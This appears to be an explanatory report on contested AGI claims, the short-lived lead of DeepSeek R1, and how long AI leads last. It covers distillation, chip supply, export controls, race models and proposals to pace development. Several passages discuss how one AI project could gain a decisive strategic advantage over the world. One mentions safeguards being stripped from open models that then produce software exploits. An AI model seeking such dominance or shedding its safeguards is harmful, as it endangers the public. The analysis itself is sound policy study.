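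They dropped the idea two months later. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in force, and The Decoder reported the same.

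The history shows that a definition of AGI depends heavily on what people need it for. Two companies with strong commercial reasons to identify AGI tried a general description, a sum of money and an expert panel, then arranged their business so that they would not have to identify it. The panel was the most sensible option because neither company could decide the question alone, but its members would still have had to choose a criterion from the same definitions as everyone else.

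The end of the clause also meant that claiming AGI no longer had legal consequences. Before April, a formal declaration by OpenAI could have started a dispute with Microsoft over technology worth billions of dollars, and after October 2025 OpenAI would have had to convince a panel. Brockman made his claim a little over four months after the clause ended. When reporters asked him in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied, as quoted by Siegler, that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

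That timing does not show that he was insincere, because models had also improved greatly since April. Commercial interests also don't explain everything the executives said. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Altman runs the same company, and he had dismissed the question two days before. Huang made the strongest claim, and he had the least to lose from exaggerating, since he sells chips to every side and had no contract that depended on the term.

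### How researchers replied

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus was right about Huang's post. Brockman had at least based his claim that the AGI era had begun on a specific ability, Astra's use of ordinary software through the screen as a person does. The argument is that an AI with this ability no longer needs a special connection to each program, so it could take on a great deal of office work. But Astra still failed a good many tasks on OpenAI's own computer-use tests.

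Walsh said he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Johnson argued that nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI, because the term has no stable definition, and that a high score on a test shows only that a system is good at that test. Her first point is sound. If her second were right, we could learn nothing general from any test, and ARC-AGI-3 was at least designed so that practice on one game would not help much with the next.

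Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of its prompts. That may explain some of the scores OpenAI measured itself, but it is a poor explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 result. ARC Prize ran that test, and Astra scored eight times as high as its predecessor in a set-up that gave neither model special help.

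Some researchers based their doubts on their own experience with the model. Ben Goertzel, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first point is a weak criticism because, by the definition used in most forecasts, an AI that did everything Goertzel could do, and did it faster, would be AGI. His complaint about creativity is harder to test, and mathematicians had made a similar one about OpenAI's unit distance proof in May.

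The most substantial disagreement is about memory. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a model stores what it learns in its parameters or in a file of notes, as long as it adapts to the person using it. He thought notes had already taken models much further than anyone expected two years earlier.

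ARC Prize's standard set-up nearly tests that view, because it lets a model keep only its notes. Astra's notes were unusually good, with a compact shorthand it invented for each game to record positions, rules and planned moves in a few symbols. Even so, it scored 62.7% with notes alone and almost 100% when it could also keep its reasoning. So notes preserve much of what a model has learned, but they leave out something important even within a single game. Software that keeps the reasoning solves this for hours of play. Nobody has shown that it would work for a job that lasts for months, where the record becomes far too long to keep and the model has to select the parts that will matter.

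By Chollet's standard, AGI arrives when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI, and ARC Prize has now seen models master three sets of such tasks. It is considering open-ended innovation and self-improving AI, among other subjects, for its next test, and most people would find those two very hard. If ARC Prize can no longer think of small, self-contained tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, that is evidence for Brockman's view. The remaining tasks, such as keeping a café stocked, are easy to describe but take months to test.

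## DeepSeek R1 and how long a lead in AI lasts

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it. OpenAI had released an early version of o1 four months before. A company that built AGI first might gain enormous power if its lead lasted a year, but little more than publicity if rivals followed within weeks. R1 was an early sign that leads in reasoning models could be short.

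### How DeepSeek caught up

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the model with the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in mid-December 2024:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched the full o1 at mathematics and contest programming, the skills that reinforcement learning improves most, about five weeks after the full o1's release and four months after o1-preview's. The lead lasted longer in other areas, and R1 still answered far fewer factual questions correctly.

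DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by training its base model, V3, with reinforcement learning on checkable problems alone. R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To make a model people could use, DeepSeek trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It had that model write about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and used the full set for further training. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and, towards the end, answers that people would like.

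These extra stages made R1 much more pleasant to use but raised its AIME score by only two points. A rival who wanted the mathematical skill therefore needed a strong base model, plenty of problems with checkable answers and, by DeepSeek's account, 512 chips for less than two weeks. DeepSeek also published the method. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that the company released the model's weights (its parameters) under a licence that allows almost any use, but did not release the training data.

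### What the cost figures covered

Newspapers reported that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. The figure comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million for the final training of V3. The reasoning training for R1 added $294,000, for a total of $5.87 million.

DeepSeek stated that the V3 cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called it "misleading" because of the missing research costs. That omission is large because AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Some commentators concluded that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, but that comparison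 is meaningful only if both figures cover the same expenses.

DeepSeek had still been efficient. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that R1 was also about 30 times cheaper to use, though part of that difference may have been OpenAI's profit margin.

Investors saw the news as a threat to chip companies, because developers who could do more with fewer chips might buy fewer of them. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which cut its market value by $593 billion, a record one-day loss for any company (Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms as Nvidia loses nearly $600b* (2025)). The shares began to recover the next day. But demand for chips grew so much that by 2026 even the rent on old Nvidia chips was rising.

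Sam Altman praised R1 and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Several Chinese companies began publishing their models' weights, and Baidu gave up its policy of keeping its weights secret. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the threat was exaggerated. He wrote that it was "temporarily the case that several companies can produce good reasoning models" because the new kind of training was still cheap. He expected the companies with the most chips to pull ahead as they scaled it up.

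### How long leads have been since

Amodei's prediction has held up against companies with few chips but not against the other large American ones. The ARC-AGI-3 games give a recent example. These scores come from ARC Prize:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.46% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.81% |
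| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% |

ARC Prize labels the column only "Date", but the dates appear to be release dates rather than testing dates. For example, the list dates a DeepSeek model with the version number 0731 to 31 July and the Chinese model Kimi K3 to 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also gives 16 July as the day Kimi K3's developer announced it.

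Going by these dates, Google came close to Astra's score in six weeks and Anthropic in ten. The comparison is rough, because scores in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* can come from either of the two set-ups, and Astra's results differed greatly between them. Six weeks is too short for Google to have copied Astra, since a large training run alone takes months, so Google must already have been working towards the same result. A forecast that already accounted for Astra's score should therefore hardly change because of Google's.

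DeepSeek's 5.81% is far below 99.95%, but a gap in scores can be a poor guide to a gap in time. OpenAI's best model had scored only 7.8% in July, so DeepSeek was at least three months behind, and perhaps not much more. V4.1 Flash is also one of DeepSeek's smaller models. Nobody knows whether DeepSeek can repeat the jump that OpenAI made between July and September.

Measures that combine many tests are steadier. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) with the best closed ones on every day from January to May 2026. For each day, it measured how long it had been since the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, or six under a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher score. Epoch AI also compared Chinese models with American ones. Other estimates come from *How far behind are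 open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, and from Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Who trails whom | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed, early 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Open models behind closed | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
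| Open models behind closed | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Open models behind closed, August 2026 | Hacking skills (AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |
| Open models behind closed, October 2026 | Hacking skills (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |

Open models trail by more on private benchmarks, which their developers haven't seen, than on public ones. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that its developer chose to publish, but it scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where Fable had scored 89.2% a month earlier. The leading companies also don't release some of their models, so open models probably lag by closer to eight months than four. The gap was smallest around the release of R1, which fits Amodei's view that R1 appeared at an unusually favourable moment.

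### What makes a lead last

Long before the question arose in AI, economists studied how pioneers keep their lead. In *First-Mover Advantages*, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery (1988) identified three ways. A pioneer can learn things that rivals don't know, buy up scarce resources first, or win customers who find it costly to switch. They also noted that followers have their own advantages, since they can copy what worked and avoid the pioneer's mistakes.

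Computing power is the scarce resource in AI, and the leading companies have much more of it than Chinese companies do. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

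Horinger is growing, but too slowly to catch up with the largest site. Epoch AI expects it to go from the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 141,000 by early 2028, or 1.7 times as many (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). By Epoch AI's figures, the record capacity for a single site has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate it would more than quadruple over the same period. Horinger would then have about 3% of the capacity of the largest site. Comparing two sites doesn't show how two countries compare, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. But the gap in chip supply is also large. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

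Customers help a leader mainly by funding its next model, and they also supply some useful data on what people want from AI. But a business that rents a model over the internet can usually switch to a better one with little work, so a leader can't count on keeping its customers once a rival passes it.

Knowledge is the hardest advantage to keep. Epoch describes three ways it escapes:

- Rivals can work out a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Simply knowing that something is possible also persuades others to spend money on it.
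- Researchers change jobs and take ideas with them. This helps both sides, though, and American companies pay young researchers roughly twice as much as DeepSeek does.
- Rivals can train on a leading model's answers, which people loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese company, Moonshot, of doing this with Claude.

DeepSeek used distillation to train smaller open models on R1's answers. One scored 72.6% on the AIME, not far below R1's 79.8%. The smallest scored only 28.9%, so a model can be too small to learn well this way. DeepSeek says that the web pages it collected to train V3's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it did not include them deliberately.

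Epoch guesses that distillation can make a follower's computing power several times more effective, which narrows a tenfold disadvantage without removing it. A follower also has to run its own reinforcement learning to do well on varied tasks, and a leader can withhold its best models. This explains fairly well why the measurements show companies with similar numbers of chips weeks apart, and those with a tenth as many several months behind but not falling hopelessly far back.

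### What happens if AI speeds up research

All these leads come from a period when most companies' research moved at roughly similar speeds. If one company's AI made that company's research much faster, as METR thinks has begun to happen at Anthropic, a short lead could grow.

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a rival, and AI then triples the speed of the leader's research for six months. In that time the leader makes 18 months of progress at the ordinary pace and the rival makes 6, so the lead grows from 3 months to 15. If the rival reaches the same speed after two months, the leader has by then made 6 months of progress and the rival 2, so the lead stops growing at 7 months.

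Those 7 months measure the lead in ability, however, and the lead in calendar time has shrunk. The rival now works three times as fast, so it can reach the leader's current level in 2.3 months.

If each company's rate of progress depended only on how good its own AI was, the rival would reach every stage exactly three months after the leader, however sharply progress accelerated. The gap in ability would still widen during the acceleration. To extend its lead beyond three months, the leader would need something the rival couldn't get by waiting, such as more chips to run automated researchers on, or better secrecy.

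Anthropic's leading rivals have probably sped up along with it. If Anthropic had worked at twice the ordinary pace since October 2025 while they had not sped up at all, it would have gained a year of ordinary progress on them. No such gap appears in public results, and OpenAI was the first to master ARC-AGI-3. Companies with a tenth of the chips may find it harder to speed up, and Epoch expects AI-assisted research to widen their disadvantage over the next few years.

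### Staying ahead, racing and spreading power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". He argued that whether any project gets one depends largely on how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, one project will probably finish before any other has started. If it takes decades, several projects will go through the transition at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

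A measured lead of six weeks would be decisive only if the step took about that long or less, while a lead of eight months could matter even if the step took a year. A long lead is not enough by itself, though. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, but did not come to dominate the world. It had few bombs at first, and using them to stop a rival would have meant starting a war. A leader in AI would also have to turn its technical ability into power over people who could see what was happening.

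Those who want their own side to stay ahead argue that somebody will be first and that it should be somebody careful. Amodei used R1 to argue for tighter American controls on chip exports. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he thought the controls were slowing China down because DeepSeek had only come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. The Council on Foreign Relations makes the same case with later figures. It calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028.

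Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion, that controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. The controls probably did have this effect, but American companies can use DeepSeek's published ideas on ten times as many chips, and open models have fallen further behind since R1. The evidence so far favours Amodei on the narrow question of whether controls preserve a lead.

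*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), uses a mathematical model to examine a separate question, whether trying to preserve a lead makes anyone safer. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

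Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can just overtake it by choosing s − d. Overtaking is then worth s − d to that team, while staying behind is worth s × (1 − e). The second team is content to stay behind as long as s is no more than d ÷ e, so this is as much safety as the leader can afford:

| Leader's advantage (d) | Enmity (e) | Safety of the winning AI | Chance of disaster |
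|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | none |

Rivalry reduces safety because a team that is close behind and hates losing will take risks to get ahead. More teams can make this worse, since the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly over a range, the average gap between the top two falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. More surprisingly, the paper finds that the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. Public leaderboards give teams this kind of information.

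The model gives some support to both sides of the debate over export controls. A bigger lead makes the winner safer, which is the argument for controls, but less enmity also makes the winner safer, and controls may increase enmity. The percentages themselves mean little, because the model assumes a single prize and a leader who wants only to win. Real companies also earn money by being faster, so they may not use a lead to improve safety, as the leader in the model does. But they also face regulators, and customers who dislike unsafe products.

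Other people regard short leads as good news. When rivals follow quickly, no company can charge high prices for long, and none has sole control of the most capable AI. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. But anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Defenders had at most seven months between closed models gaining such skills and open models gaining them.

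How much weight each argument deserves depends on what one expects AI to do next:

| | AI speeds up research only a little | AI speeds up research more and more |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within a few years | The first company earns high profits for some months, and then competition lowers prices | A few months could mean a large gap in ability, so who leads and how carefully they work matter a great deal |
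| AGI decades away | Today's leads will be forgotten | Today's leads matter little, but the supply of chips when the acceleration starts could matter a lot |

A lead of months comes close to what Bostrom described only in the top-right cell. The case for competition is strongest in the left-hand column and weaker on the right, where a rival three months behind may be too far behind to act as a check.

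### Slowing down together

If racing is dangerous and a lead is too short to leave time for safety work, the remaining option is for competitors to agree on a pace. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a milder statement, *Pacing the frontier*. According to Wiblin, it calls for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to manage the speed of AI development, but it leaves open when to use them to slow down.

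The measured leads suggest how long anyone could pause without such an agreement. A company that stopped work for two months would lose a lead like the one Astra had on ARC-AGI-3. If all the American companies stopped together, the best Chinese and open models would catch up in perhaps four to ten months, or sooner if their developers used the time to copy the American models. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

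Each side would also want to check that the other was keeping its word. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch estimated the capacity of Horinger partly from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment. Satellites can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so an agreement would need inspectors or monitoring equipment. It would also need limits that tighten over time, because R1 showed how much less computing power a follower may need once somebody else has found a method that works.

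Pacing also has drawbacks. If AGI is decades away, a slowdown now would delay useful products and do little for safety, since nobody yet knows what the dangerous systems will look like. If AGI is a few years away and AI is already speeding up its own development, a delay of a few months may be very valuable, but there is little time left to negotiate one. Preparing the tools in advance, as the employees propose, has much smaller drawbacks than slowing down too early or negotiating too late, and it doesn't require knowing which forecast is right.
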